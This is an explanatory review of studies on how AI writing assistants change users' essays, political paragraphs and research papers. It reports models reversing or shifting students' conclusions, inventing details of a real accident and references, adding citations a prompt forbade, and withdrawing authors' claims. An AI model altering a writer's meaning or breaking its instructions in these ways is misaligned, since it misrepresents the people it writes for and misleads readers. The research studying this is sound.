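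The rise in both positive and negative words could come partly from denser prose, without any stronger feeling. The researchers counted emotion words as a share of all words, and the models had removed many pronouns and other small grammatical words, so the remaining words, including the emotional ones, made up a larger share of the text. The measured increases are also well short of the "roughly doubling" described in the paper's introduction. The rise may therefore be weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that assistants make writing bland.

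### "Minimal" edits and grammar corrections

When Abdulhai and colleagues told models to "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count," pronouns fell by 31–56% and adjectives rose by 40–87%. Claude Haiku's vocabulary diverged from the draft by 0.57 on average, more than when the instruction was to revise the essay. They report that large changes remained even when they asked for minimal edits, but this instruction doesn't ask the model to change as little as possible. The results are useful to anyone who asks a chatbot to "rewrite" something, which is a very common request, but they don't show that a model will ignore a request to leave most of the text alone.

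The results for grammar edits also need careful reading, because the models had conflicting instructions. They were told to revise the essay for grammar, but in the runs behind the main results they also had the expert's comments, which asked for better claims and evidence as well as better wording. Without the comments, the average shift in meaning on one set of embeddings was 0.012 for Gemini and 0.013 for GPT-5 mini. With the comments, it was 0.033 and 0.042, about three times as large.

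A second set of embeddings, on a different scale, covers edits made when neither prompt included the comments. Grammar edits moved the essays by 0.039 for Gemini and 0.051 for GPT-5 mini, while "minimal" rewrites moved them by 0.347 and 0.240. By this measure, a plain request to correct the grammar leaves the meaning nearly intact. This result is much more reassuring than the paper's abstract, which stresses that grammar edits made with expert feedback still alter the meaning significantly.

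A single sentence can contain a serious error even when the average shift is small. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". In its grammar edit, Claude Haiku reversed the comparison to say that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits. It kept the conclusion that America is not ready, so the reason now contradicts the conclusion. It also deleted "perhaps", which made the claim more assertive, and added "until we can implement them efficiently", which made the opposition temporary.

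### A wary essay that became a supportive one

One student began her draft with the night of her roommate's twenty-first birthday, when friends on their way to the party slid off a slippery road into a tree. She then weighs self-driving cars. She writes that human error causes most crashes but computers make mistakes too, and that the cars would help people with disabilities and the environment. She concludes that she is "wary of the notion of automatic cars" and would not buy one, because driving is calming and enjoyable.

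The expert's comments went to both the student and GPT-5 mini. Their revisions came to different conclusions:

| Version | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| First draft | Wary, would not buy one, enjoys driving |
| Student's revision | Society should not popularize self-driving cars |
| GPT-5 mini, asked to revise | Supports continued development and careful integration, would not buy one now |
| GPT-5 mini, asked to rewrite at similar length | Wary, would not buy one, enjoys driving |
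| GPT-5 mini, asked to revise for grammar | Wary, would not buy one, enjoys driving |
| GPT-5 mini, asked to complete or expand | Supports regulated deployment, would not buy one until it is proven |

The student resolved her doubts by turning against the cars, adding that they would destroy jobs and make people less attentive to the world around them. GPT-5 mini's general revision resolved the same doubts in the cars' favor, though it kept the word "wary" and her refusal to buy one. Her draft set no time limit on that refusal, but the revision made it temporary by saying that she would not purchase one "at this time". This is an ungrounded qualification, because nothing in the draft suggests that she is waiting for better technology. The model also deleted her enjoyment of driving, the one reason for refusing that safer cars would not remove.

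Her first draft was ambivalent, so a human editor who had to choose a thesis for her might also have chosen wrongly. But an editor could have asked her, which the model had no chance to do in this setup. The two lighter prompts kept her conclusion, which suggests the danger is greatest when a writer asks the model to improve an argument that is still unsettled.

The model also changed the facts. The draft gives no cause for the accident, but the general revision attributes it to poor road conditions, impaired judgment and a lapse of attention. The slippery road is now icy. In the expanded version, the narrator remembers "how ordinary that trip felt—laughing, distracted, in a rush", although the student was waiting at the other end, not riding in the car. If she had published that under her name, she would have misrepresented something that happened to people she knew.

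### A common destination on the supportive side

Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the revisions drifted towards supporting self-driving cars, which differs from their finding about the money essays. A drift towards support in essays both for and against the cars would resemble the effect of a deliberately slanted assistant. If models only made people neutral, the two groups of essays would converge on a middle position.

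The claim is less well supported than the vocabulary counts. The researchers base it on reading the essays and did not report how many changed sides, although they had a model label the stance of every money essay. The common direction in the embeddings doesn't show that essays changed sides, because it may reflect style. One of the main examples was also already in favour of the cars before the revision. The student had listed four objections but concluded that the benefits outweighed them. GPT-5 mini reduced the objections to a remark that the technology is imperfect, and called deployment "the responsible course". The revised essay takes the same side, but probably more strongly.

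The longer examples in the appendix suggest more specifically which position the essays move toward. GPT-5 mini repeatedly recommended introducing the cars gradually, under regulation and after more testing. It did so both for the wary student and for an enthusiast who had written that traffic incidents "could eventually cease". In the revised versions, crashes would fall substantially if the technology was reliable and governments regulated it well.

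The stance of an opponent's essay changed less. The draft called the cars "more of a hindrance to society than a help". The general revision still argued firmly against replacing ordinary cars. But the "minimal" rewrite said only that the cars "present serious trade-offs", and the grammar edit limited the objection to the near term and recommended further testing.

Essays revised to express this kind of conditional support can become less extreme overall and still shift to one side. In a hypothetical case, suppose the revisions end up near 60 on a scale of support for the cars from 0 to 100, where extremity is the distance from 50. An essay that started at 20 would go from an extremity of 30 to 10, and one that started at 90 would go from 40 to 10. One that started at 50 would become slightly more extreme. A model could therefore moderate most essays and still leave the average essay supporting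 the cars.

Not every model behaved this way. One student thought that the cars were premature and warned that they would eliminate many jobs. Claude Haiku's expansion of this essay predicted "catastrophic job losses" and a possible recession, which is more extreme and assertive than anything in the draft. GPT-5 mini's expansion recommended a "cautious, staged approach". Whether an assistant appears to soften or intensify the same argument could therefore depend on the model. The appendix contains only six essays, which the researchers picked to show a range of student voices, so it cannot show how common either pattern is.

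### Shorter and more persuasive arguments

Huber and Niklaus (2025), in *CLEAR*, reached a much more favourable conclusion from some of the same material. They asked six language models to improve arguments from several collections, including the car essays, and compared the results with the originals on 57 measures. Two of the models produced barely legible text, which left four. Huber and Niklaus analysed a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 most closely. Its prompt contained three examples of revisions but none of the expert's comments on the essays.

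The models usually shortened the texts, by averages of 4.66% to 37.39%, but a collection of very short arguments grew by about 40%. The rewrites used longer words and fewer sentences. On the students' first drafts, Llama merged sentences between five and six times per essay on average, but added or deleted a whole sentence less than once. Llama's edits were closer to condensing than to the free rewriting of GPT-5 mini, whose general revision of the birthday essay was longer than the draft.

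Language models also rated the rewritten arguments as more persuasive and more coherent in almost every case. These ratings may be biased toward the style that models produce, so Huber and Niklaus had two people with a background in computer science compare 20 pairs of texts from each collection without knowing which text was the rewrite. The raters preferred the rewrite 79% of the time but agreed with each other on only 65.83% of the texts. They would have agreed on about 67% if each had picked the rewrite 79% of the time with no shared view of which rewrites were good. They apparently shared little beyond a general preference for the models' prose.

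Huber and Niklaus also concluded that the meaning of the texts did not change, which seems to contradict Abdulhai and colleagues. Different models and prompts could explain some of the disagreement, but the two teams also looked for different things. Huber and Niklaus measured sentiment and argument structure, read ten of Llama's rewrites from each collection, and acknowledged that they had left out most aspects of content. They did not check systematically whether each rewrite reached the same conclusion as the original. In the rewrites they read, Llama kept a student's dubious claim about cars driving down stairs, but when an author had cited references, it sometimes invented more.

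The results on tone differ too. Nearly half the texts Llama rewrote became noticeably more negative, and only about a quarter became noticeably more positive. Because the originals were slightly positive on average, Huber and Niklaus describe this as a move towards neutral. The average change was tiny, from 13.18% to 11.39% on a scale where 100% is wholly positive. A text can also gain both positive and negative words, as the car essays did in the other study, while the balance between them hardly changes.

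A more persuasive essay is an improvement only if it argues for what its author believes. The raters in *CLEAR* had never met the students, so they could not judge whether the essays did this, and an embedding cannot measure it either. The obvious test would be to show writers the revised version and ask whether they would sign it.

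## How blind readers judge people who write with AI

In the main study of *Measuring and mitigating persona distortions from AI writing assistance* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), people expressed a political opinion in their own words, edited an AI version of the same opinion, and said which version they preferred. Strangers then read both versions and described the person they imagined had written each. Two follow-up studies tested ways to reduce the differences between these descriptions, and two more measured readers' trust in the writers and how much the paragraphs changed readers' minds.

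### One opinion, two paragraphs

The 1,501 writers were UK adults who matched the census on age, gender and race. Each wrote about three political propositions from a pool of 100, such as "The UK should mandate COVID-19 vaccinations for all eligible citizens." The researchers took the issues from real conversations between people and AI models, and included equal numbers of propositions that suited left-wing and right-wing views.

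For each proposition, the writer rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons as bullet points, and turned those into a paragraph of at least 100 words. The rating, the bullet points or the paragraph then went to Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o, which were leading chatbots when the study began in June 2025. The model wrote a paragraph of 100 to 150 words if it received a rating or bullet points. If it received a paragraph, it had to "improve" or "rewrite" it without changing the length. Every writer worked with all three models and all three kinds of input, paired at random.

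The writer then edited the AI paragraph until it reflected their opinion. By then they had worked out and written down their reasons, so the model had much less chance to shape their thinking than the slanted assistants, whose suggestions appeared mid-sentence. The study mainly measures whether the text misrepresents an opinion the writer already holds.

A separate group of 10,017 UK adults gave the paragraphs about 2.9 million ratings on 29 attributes, covering political opinion, writing quality, personality, emotions and demographics. The main analysis used each AI paragraph as the writer had left it. It excluded the 15.7% of cases in which the writer preferred their own version, because people would probably not send text they liked less. The results held when the researchers included those cases, and when they used only the first paragraph each reader saw, to rule out effects of fatigue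 or comparison with other paragraphs.

### More extreme and more confident, but less angry

Readers' impressions changed on all 29 attributes. These are five of the average changes:

| Impression of the writer or text | Change with AI, on a 0–100 scale |
|---|---|
| Extremity of political opinion | +4.3 |
| Confidence | +7.4 |
| Informativeness | +22.7 |
| Optimism | +9.5 |
| Anger | −3.2 |

Readers also found AI-assisted paragraphs clearer (+9.0) and more relevant (+8.3). They judged the writers friendlier (+4.5), more hopeful (+8.9) and very slightly less open to changing their views (−0.7).

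Extremity and perceived confidence both rose, which contradicts the idea that assistants make people's opinions milder, at least for short political paragraphs. Both gains were modest. Readers' confidence ratings varied so much that the average gain was only about a third of a standard deviation, and extremity rose by fewer points than confidence did.

The drop in anger may explain why AI-assisted writing can still come across as bland. With AI help, a resident's letter could demand the closure of Mill Road more firmly but sound less angry. Whether readers called it milder would depend on whether they were judging its temper or its opinion. The "more neutral tone" that Huber and Niklaus found in rewritten arguments also concerned sentiment, and it doesn't show that the arguments took a more neutral stance.

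Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions of writers with the writers' own answers to the same questions, such as how confident they were. Readers were less accurate when they read the AI-assisted paragraphs, so on the whole the assistants moved impressions away from how writers saw themselves. This suggests that the firmer paragraphs weren't simply correcting for people underselling their opinions when they write unaided, although people's descriptions of their own confidence are not a perfect standard.

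Readers also thought people who wrote with AI were more privileged. With AI, the odds that a reader placed the writer at a higher level of education were 5.3 times as great, and the odds for a higher level of income were 4.4 times as great. The odds that a reader took the writer for a native English speaker were 4.1 times as great, which would raise a 50% chance to about 80%. Perceived race hardly changed, with the odds of seeming White only 1.1 times as great. Some people would welcome such changes, such as an immigrant whose English puts employers off. But the changes also hide things that readers may want to know and writers may want to show.

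### What the model was given

The distortions were largest when the model received the least input. Readers rated 20 attributes from 0 to 100, and the average change across them was 10.2 points when the model received only the agreement rating and 9.8 when it received bullet points. The change was 5.9 points when the model improved a full paragraph and 4.5 when it rewrote one.

Giving the model the writer's reasons therefore made little difference, while giving it the writer's own wording cut the distortion roughly in half. This suggests that much of the distortion comes from the model's phrasing and added detail, and less from wrong guesses about why the writer holds an opinion. It is also a reason to write a draft before turning to an assistant. But these averages include gains in clarity and relevance that writers wanted, so a lower average doesn't always mean better paragraphs.

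Extremity followed a slightly different pattern, rising most when the model worked from bullet points. A list of reasons for banning something shows which side the writer is on, but often not how strongly they feel, which a rating of 62 out of 100 does show. Without that information, the model may express a firmer opinion than the writer holds, although the researchers did not test this by giving it the rating and the reasons together.

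The choice of model mattered much less. The average change was 8.4 points for Claude and ChatGPT and 8.3 for DeepSeek, and no two models produced significant changes in opposite directions on any attribute. One company's decisions about its chatbot are therefore unlikely to have caused these changes.

### Convergence at the confident end

AI also made writers seem more alike. When readers rated how confident the writers seemed, the standard deviation fell from 24.1 for people's own paragraphs to 20.5 for the AI-assisted ones, while the average rose. The spread of ratings narrowed significantly on 22 of the 29 attributes.

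The average can rise while the spread narrows if hesitant writers gain more than confident ones. For example, if one writer's confidence rating rose from 40 to 55 and another's from 80 to 83, both would seem more confident, but the gap between them would shrink from 40 points to 28. The scale may also narrow the spread, because a writer already rated near 100 has little room to rise.

The assistants homogenized the writing without blunting it, because the spread narrowed towards the assertive end of the scale rather than the hesitant end. Readers lose information whichever way it narrows. A council that receives fifty confident letters about Mill Road can't easily tell which residents have thought about it for years and which had a vague preference and used an assistant to write about it.

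### Writers approved the results

The UK writers could change anything in the AI paragraph, but they edited it only 23% of the time, and most edits were minor. The median similarity between the text before and after editing was 0.96, where 1 means identical. Bhat and colleagues found that being able to reject or alter text made people feel in control of a slanted assistant, but the UK writers mostly left the AI's text as it was.

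Writers preferred the AI paragraph to their own in 63.0% of cases and had no preference in about a fifth. They had already finished their own paragraphs, so they did not choose the AI version to save effort. In just over half of the cases where they preferred it, they said it reflected their opinion better than what they had written.

The researchers also asked writers how acceptable various changes would be. On a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 is ambivalent, writers gave an average of 80.8 to seeming clearer and 72.5 to seeming more informative, but only 35.0 to seeming more politically extreme. They would apparently rather seem more moderate than more extreme, since 45% objected to an assistant making them seem more moderate and about 69% to one making them seem more extreme.

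Röttger and colleagues see a tension between these answers and the writers' choices, but the two can be consistent. A person judging a single paragraph sees a clear, well-informed version of their case, and a shift of about four points in extremity is probably too small to notice. Larger changes were generally more welcome (*r* = 0.67), so a writer could object to the extremity and still reasonably prefer the paragraph as a whole.

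### Warnings that changed nothing

If writers accept distortions only because they don't know about them, a warning should help. The second study repeated the procedure with 669 new writers, some of whom had to acknowledge a pop-up notice before editing and again before choosing. One group read that AI tends to make writing clearer and more relevant. Another read that it tends to make political opinions seem more extreme and writers seem less open to changing their views. A third group read all four points, and the rest saw no notice.

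Without a notice, writers edited 23.1% of the AI paragraphs and strictly preferred 57.8% of them. None of the notices changed either figure significantly. With about 160 writers per group, each making three choices, the study could have missed a change of five or six percentage points, but it should have detected a large one. Similarly, in the slanted-assistant experiments, telling people about the bias did not stop their opinions from shifting.

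General knowledge about AI may not protect people from misjudging their AI-assisted work either. The Transmitter describes a study in which people used ChatGPT to answer questions from a law school admission test. Those who knew more about AI were more confident in their performance but judged it less accurately.

Another kind of notice did change how people wrote. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026), 149 people in India and the United States did two writing tasks with an AI, and some first saw an overview of the values it supposedly held. Those who saw it relied less on the AI's suggestions, and their texts tended to be more varied. Believing that an assistant has different values may give writers a reason to resist each suggestion, whereas a warning about "extreme" opinions still requires them to judge whether a particular paragraph is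 too extreme. The experiments also used different tasks, and it is easier to ignore a suggestion than to find fault with a finished paragraph that one mostly likes. Writers who rely less on an AI may still misstate their opinions.

### Asking the model to preserve the writer's stance

The third study, with 769 writers and 2,543 readers, tested two ways of correcting the text before the writer saw it. It used only bullet points as input, because extremity had risen most with that kind of input. Each writer got one ordinary AI paragraph, one from a model given an extra instruction, and one chosen by a selection procedure.

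The extra 113-word instruction told the model that AI assistance makes people seem more extreme, that most writers dislike this, and that it should not distort the writer's stance. Readers still found the writers 6.2 points more extreme than in their own paragraphs, compared with 7.4 points without the instruction. The difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.08). Röttger and colleagues call the instruction ineffective. It did not solve the problem, but the data are also consistent with a small benefit.

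A more general instruction also failed. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) told nine models to preserve the voice and meaning of short texts on contested topics while drafting or improving social media posts. All nine still shifted the opinions, significantly so in all but a few combinations of model and topic. For example, a model from Google's Gemma family moved posts on feminism towards support, whether the original was for or against it. It also moved posts towards support on every other topic in that set except atheism, where it moved them towards opposition.

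That is a different kind of change from the one in the UK study. A push towards feminism makes its supporters more extreme and its opponents less so. The measurement is also less direct. Tsirtsis and colleagues scored each post by comparing its embedding with those of posts by known supporters and opponents, and a change of style can affect such a score. But the bias shifted predictably when they gave the models a political ideology to follow, so the scores seem to reflect at least some real differences of opinion.

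### Choosing the least distorted draft

The selection procedure, which Röttger and colleagues call reranking, worked much better. The model writes several drafts, and the procedure picks the one that readers should find closest to the writer in how extreme it is. To predict readers' impressions, the researchers trained two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as reward models on ratings from the main study. One, *f*para, predicts the political stance that readers will see in a paragraph, from 0 to 100. The other, *f*bullet, reads only the bullet points and predicts the stance readers would see in the writer's own paragraph.

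For each draft *k*, the procedure computes how much more extreme it should seem than the writer's own text:

δ*k* = |*f*para(*k*) − 50| − |*f*bullet − 50|.

It then multiplies the size of δ*k* by the share of writers who had objected to that kind of change (0.688 if the draft is too extreme, 0.448 if it is not) and chooses the draft with the lowest result.

Suppose the writer's own paragraph should come across as 70, which is 20 points from neutral. A draft at 82 is 12 points too extreme and gets a penalty of about 8.3. A draft at 73 gets about 2.1, and one at 66 gets about 1.8. The procedure picks the draft at 66 even though the one at 73 is closer, because writers mind exaggeration more than understatement. The formula also ignores which side a draft takes, so a draft at 30 would get no penalty even though it argues the opposite case. That should rarely matter when every draft comes from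 the same bullet points, but a safer version would check which side each draft takes.

Reranking reduced the rise in extremity from 7.4 points to 3.4, a cut of 54.6%. This is a strong result given that *f*bullet's predictions on new examples missed readers' actual ratings by an average of 9.28 points, more than the distortion it was helping to correct. Errors in both directions partly cancel out over many writers, but reranking could still choose badly for any one person.

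Writers strictly preferred 48.8% of the reranked paragraphs to their own, compared with 58.9% of the ordinary AI paragraphs. Reranking also reduced some of the gains they valued, by about 27% each for confidence and clarity and about 17% for apparent knowledge. Distortion shrank more for attributes whose reader ratings were more closely correlated with extremity (*r* = 0.72).

The researchers conclude that the welcome and unwelcome effects are entangled, which would give companies little incentive to build less distorting assistants. But the evidence shows only that this particular method reduced both. The procedure selected drafts for extremity alone, so it could choose an unclear draft over a clear one. A version that also rewarded clarity might have kept more of the welcome effects. Asking a model for a batch of different drafts may also produce weaker prose than asking for one. Picking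 drafts from the batch at random would have shown how much of the drop in preference came from that.

### Trust and persuasion

The last two studies tested whether these impressions affect what readers do and think. Both used the same 800 paragraphs from the main study, paired by writer. All the AI paragraphs came from bullet points. Half of the pairs were the ones where AI had changed readers' impressions the most, averaged over 20 attributes, and half were the ones where it had changed them the least.

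For the trust study, 802 new readers played a game with real money. In each of four rounds, they read a paragraph, received 20p, and decided how much of it to give to the author. They were told the author would receive triple that amount and could return some of it, so it made sense to give more to someone who seemed trustworthy. There was no live author, and the researchers paid back one and a half times whatever the reader had given. Readers gave 1.56p more when the paragraph was AI-assisted. The difference was 2.49p for the most distorted pairs and 0.58p for the least distorted.

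The persuasion study measured 7,996 people's agreement with a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after they read a paragraph about it. AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.41 points further towards the paragraph's side than unaided ones did. The advantage was 2.87 points for the most distorted pairs and undetectable for the least distorted.

Röttger and colleagues infer that the effects come from distortion rather than from AI assistance itself. But they didn't randomly assign which paragraphs were distorted. AI had its largest effects on informativeness, so a pair would easily count as highly distorted if the person's paragraph contained little information and the model added more. Readers may have trusted and believed the AI paragraph because it gave better reasons. That would still mislead them about the writer's knowledge, but it wouldn't mean that greater extremity or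 confidence had persuaded them. Comparing pairs that differed in extremity but were equally informative would be a more direct test.

The trust result also depends on readers not knowing about the AI; they thought another participant had written the paragraph. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people trusted others less for disclosing that they used AI. It also cites a study by Rae in which labelling text as AI-assisted made its creators seem less qualified and less hard-working, though it didn't reduce readers' trust in the quality of the text. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) adds that the loss of trust is smaller among people who view AI favourably. An assistant that makes a writer seem more competent could therefore have the opposite effect once readers learn about it.

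### How far the results extend

Röttger and colleagues point out that people may check AI text more carefully when their job or reputation depends on it. Readers outside an experiment may also know the writer, or have stronger reasons to judge them accurately. The studies covered only political opinions and only people in the UK, and the effects could differ in job applications, personal messages, other languages or later models.

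The setup may also have made writers more likely than usual to notice changes, because they had written their own paragraph before seeing the AI version and could compare the two. Someone who starts with a chatbot has no paragraph of their own and might miss a change that these writers would have caught. The low editing rate in the experiment could therefore overstate or understate how readily people accept distortions elsewhere.

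### More extreme or more neutral?

The rise in extremity seems to conflict with the trial by Abdulhai and colleagues, in which heavy users of a chatbot wrote more neutral essays about money and happiness. The studies differed in several ways, and neither team tested these differences separately.

Some of the conflict may come from differences in measurement. Röttger and colleagues averaged the extremity that human readers saw, while Abdulhai and colleagues had GPT-4o sort essays into for, against and neutral. Average extremity can rise even as more texts become neutral. For example, if one writer in ten lost 20 points of extremity and the other nine each gained about 7, the average would rise by about 4.3. Any movement by a writer who starts exactly at neutral also counts as an increase in extremity, but a judge with three labels might still call the text neutral. Having the same readers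 rate both sets of texts would show how much these differences matter.

The studies also made different comparisons. The UK study compared each writer's AI paragraph with the same person's own paragraph, so differences between people can't explain why extremity rose. In the essay trial, people chose how much to use AI, so many of the extra neutral essays may have come from heavy users who were already undecided.

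The tasks also invited different answers. A proposition that begins "The UK should" calls for agreement or disagreement, and a paragraph of 100 to 150 words leaves little room for the other side. The question "Does money lead to happiness?" invites a conditional answer, which an essay has room for. In one of the published chats, a heavy user asked the chatbot to check that the essay was between 300 and 500 words long. A longer answer to a political proposition might well include more objections and so seem less extreme, but neither study tested the effect of length.

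Perhaps the most important difference is whether the writer gave the model a stance. In the UK study the model always had one, even if it was only a number. In the essay trial, people could ask the chatbot the essay question and build an essay from its balanced reply. The two findings could both be correct if an assistant strengthens an opinion it is given but writes neutral text when it is given none.

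*Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026), a study of Reddit comments, offers some support for the first half of this explanation. It found that after ChatGPT's release, liberal users' political comments became more liberal and conservative users' more conservative, while hostility and toxicity fell. This is the same combination of more extreme opinions and less anger. Comments probably written with AI tended to echo the post they answered, which suggests that the model was building on a stance already in the conversation. But the researchers could only estimate which comments involved AI, and echoing another person's post is not quite the same as exaggerating the user's own opinion.

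The car essays are evidence that models don't always strengthen the stance they receive. Those students had supplied whole drafts, but GPT-5 mini still softened some of the opponents' essays and moved them towards conditional support. Tsirtsis and colleagues also found that models pushed opinions in a particular direction on a given topic. Such a push can't easily explain the UK result, because much of its effect on extremity should cancel out across 100 politically balanced propositions. An assistant may therefore both exaggerate the opinion it receives and pull it towards the model's usual position on the topic. The balance may depend on the topic and on how clearly the writer has stated a view.

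## Hedges and withdrawn claims in revised research papers

When Röttger and colleagues had models "improve" or "rewrite" paragraphs about politics, readers found the writers more confident. Researchers preparing a paper for peer review may instead ask for a version that critics can't fault. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, found that recent GPT models respond to such requests by adding doubts, and that one of these models often withdraws the researchers' conclusions.

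The researchers took 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers that first appeared online before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so no chatbot had helped to write them. In each paragraph, the authors explained what was new, listed their contributions, analysed results or discussed wider implications. The researchers had twelve models each revise every paragraph so that it "holds up under peer review", giving them only the paragraph and a sentence on where in the paper it came from.

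One paper tested ALTI, a method for tracing which input words a language model relies on. It explained a result on datasets of short sentences by saying that those datasets were simpler. GPT-6-astra, the newest GPT model in the study, replaced this explanation with a statement that the comparisons "do not establish that shorter inputs are inherently easier to interpret". GPT-5.5 only limited a summary sentence in the same paragraph to "the evaluated configurations".

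### Counting doubts and tracking claims

Readers need some caveats to know where a result stops applying. Liao and colleagues therefore counted only ungrounded qualifications. Suppose a report says, "Traffic on Mill Road fell by a third during the trial closure because drivers switched to the ring road." A model could add an ungrounded qualification in three ways:

- It could deny that the evidence shows something: "These counts do not establish why traffic fell."
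- It could raise a new doubt: "The school holidays may also have reduced traffic."
- It could restrict the claim to conditions it doesn't name: "In the conditions studied, traffic fell by a third."

Any of these might be a fair point, but the model had no source for it.

Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, labelled every sentence without knowing who had written it. The rate for each writer is

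*R* = 100 × (*u*₁ + *u*₂ + …) / (*n*₁ + *n*₂ + …),

where *u* is the number of sentences with an ungrounded qualification in each text and *n* is the text's length in words. If a model writes one paragraph of 150 words with two such sentences and another of 100 words with none, its rate is 100 × 2/250 = 0.8 per 100 words. A sentence counts once however many doubts it contains.

To check the labels, the researchers inserted sentences of known types into the original paragraphs. DeepSeek caught 97% of the planted qualifications and wrongly flagged 6% of the other planted sentences. Real sentences are less clear-cut, and a second model's labels agreed with DeepSeek's only moderately well (κ = 0.66, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), but both models gave GPT-6-astra the highest rate.

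DeepSeek also listed all 482 claims in the originals and looked for each one in the revisions, because the count of qualifications doesn't show what happened to the authors' own claims. A claim counted as softened if the revision made it more tentative or confined it to the tested conditions. For example, "Closing Mill Road makes it safer" might become "may make it safer" or "made it safer during the trial". A claim counted as retracted if the revision said the evidence did not show it, or that it held only in a narrower form. The revisions kept or strengthened the remaining claims, or dropped them without comment.

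### Older and newer models

| Writer | Ungrounded qualifications per 100 words | Claims softened | Claims retracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original authors | 0.04 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.02 | 15% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.08 | 14% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.07 | 15% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 24% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.14 | 20% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.29 | 28% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.31 | 27% | 0.6% |
| GPT-6-astra | 0.94 | 38% | 7.9% |
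| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.10 | 15% | 0.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.05 | 12% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.05 | 8% | 0.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.23 | 17% | 1.0% |

The authors wrote roughly one ungrounded qualification in every 2,500 words, and GPT-6-astra wrote roughly one in every 106. Most of GPT-6-astra's qualifications were statements about what the evidence did not show. It also withdrew 38 of the 482 claims, while Claude Opus 5.5 withdrew two. Softening gradually became more common over several GPT versions, but frequent withdrawals appeared only with GPT-6-astra.

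OpenAI's models are not the only ones that add qualifications. In discussion paragraphs, Grok 4.7 added 0.54 per 100 words and GPT-5.6-sol added 0.55.

GPT-5.1 and later versions ran with high reasoning effort, a setting that makes a model work through a task at length before answering. This makes them harder to compare with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. But the setting alone can't explain GPT-6-astra's results, because GPT-5.1 also used it and added few qualifications. Claude Opus 5.5 ran without extended thinking, the equivalent setting for Claude. When the researchers turned on extended thinking in a later experiment with a similar prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 still retracted only 0.2% of claims.

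In a separate task, the models wrote new paragraphs from sheets listing a paper's methods and results, with the authors' interpretations removed. The prompt did not mention peer review. GPT-6-astra still put at least one ungrounded qualification in every discussion paragraph, so it was not just reacting to authors' exaggerations.

OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which writes more concisely by default, according to company guidance described in *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* (Southern, 2026). This might reduce redundant caveats, but a concise revision can still withdraw a claim.

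### Polishing and checking are different requests

To find out what triggers the qualifications, Liao and colleagues varied the request. These are GPT-6-astra's results when the prompt said that the paper was going to a leading conference:

| Request | Claims softened | Claims retracted |
|---|---|---|
| Polish the paragraph | 11% | 0.0% |
| Maximize the chance of acceptance | 20% | 0.8% |
| State each claim as strongly as the evidence warrants | 31% | 3.1% |
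| Make it scientifically accurate | 31% | 6.6% |
| Make it hold up under peer review | 33% | 6.0% |
| Address the concerns a reviewer is likely to raise | 33% | 9.5% |

When the researchers asked all 12 models only to polish the paragraphs, none added more ungrounded qualifications than the originals contained. Similarly, a plain request to correct the grammar left the meaning of Abdulhai and colleagues' car essays nearly intact.

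Asking about a reviewer's likely concerns had the strongest effect, and even GPT-4o and Claude Opus 5.5 added qualifications in response. Asking for scientific accuracy, without mentioning review, produced about 80% as many qualifications from GPT-6-astra as the peer-review request did, and about as many from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5. The researchers had first suspected that models hedge because they expect a reviewer to attack the text, but a request to check the claims is apparently enough, and anticipated criticism adds to the effect. Asking for the best chance of acceptance had a much weaker effect, so high stakes matter less.

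Asking GPT-6-astra to match each claim to the evidence could have made some claims stronger, but the model still softened 31% of the claims, perhaps because it saw only one paragraph of evidence. An assistant given the whole paper might soften fewer claims, but the experiment did not test this.

AI models can also strip out caution when a polishing request asks for more persuasive text. In *Paper Pilot*, Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni (2026) asked GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 to make three carefully hedged paragraphs "more polished and compelling". All 45 revisions overstated the findings by removing hedges, adding superlatives or adding numbers that were not in the data. In total, the models removed 151 hedges and added 56 superlatives. Stricter instructions to stay within the evidence reduced the number of overstated revisions to 28. The test was preliminary, used invented paragraphs and relied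 on simple word counts.

*SciZoom* (2026) found that hedging words became 22.8% rarer in machine-learning abstracts after language models arrived. Researchers may ask for polish or persuasion more often than for a check of their claims, which would fit this decline.

Liao and colleagues observed only finished models, so their results can't show which part of training made some of them so cautious. Reward models that favour hedged answers are one possibility.

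### Models that review their own revisions

Some people ask a chatbot to criticise a draft and then fix the problems it found. Liao and colleagues had four models do this for three consecutive rounds, each time listing a paragraph's weaknesses as a peer reviewer would and then revising the paragraph to address them.

In one round of revision, GPT-5.5 retracted 10.8% of the authors' claims, GPT-5.6-sol 18.3% and GPT-6-astra 25.3%. The two older models retracted almost nothing in single revisions. In one paper, a revision changed the claim that a network "has better stability properties" to "we therefore do not claim that the proposed formulation has better stability properties".

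The procedure makes some weakening of claims likely, because the prompt did not allow the model to run experiments or add results. If a review asked for more evidence, the model could do little except explain, narrow or disclaim what the paper had claimed. But Claude Opus 5.5 worked under the same restrictions and retracted only 1.2% of claims in the first round and 4.6% by the third. In later rounds, however, it added citations to work published after the original paper, although the prompt forbade new citations.

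By the third round, the paragraphs were two to three times their original length, and all four models had dropped roughly a quarter or more of the original claims without comment. Dropped claims no longer count as retracted, so the fall in GPT-6-astra's retraction rate to 17.4% doesn't mean that it had restored the authors' conclusions. When the researchers read 12 of the dropped claims, they found that disclaimers had replaced about a third, and that about half had disappeared as the model rewrote the paragraph into definitions and statements of scope.

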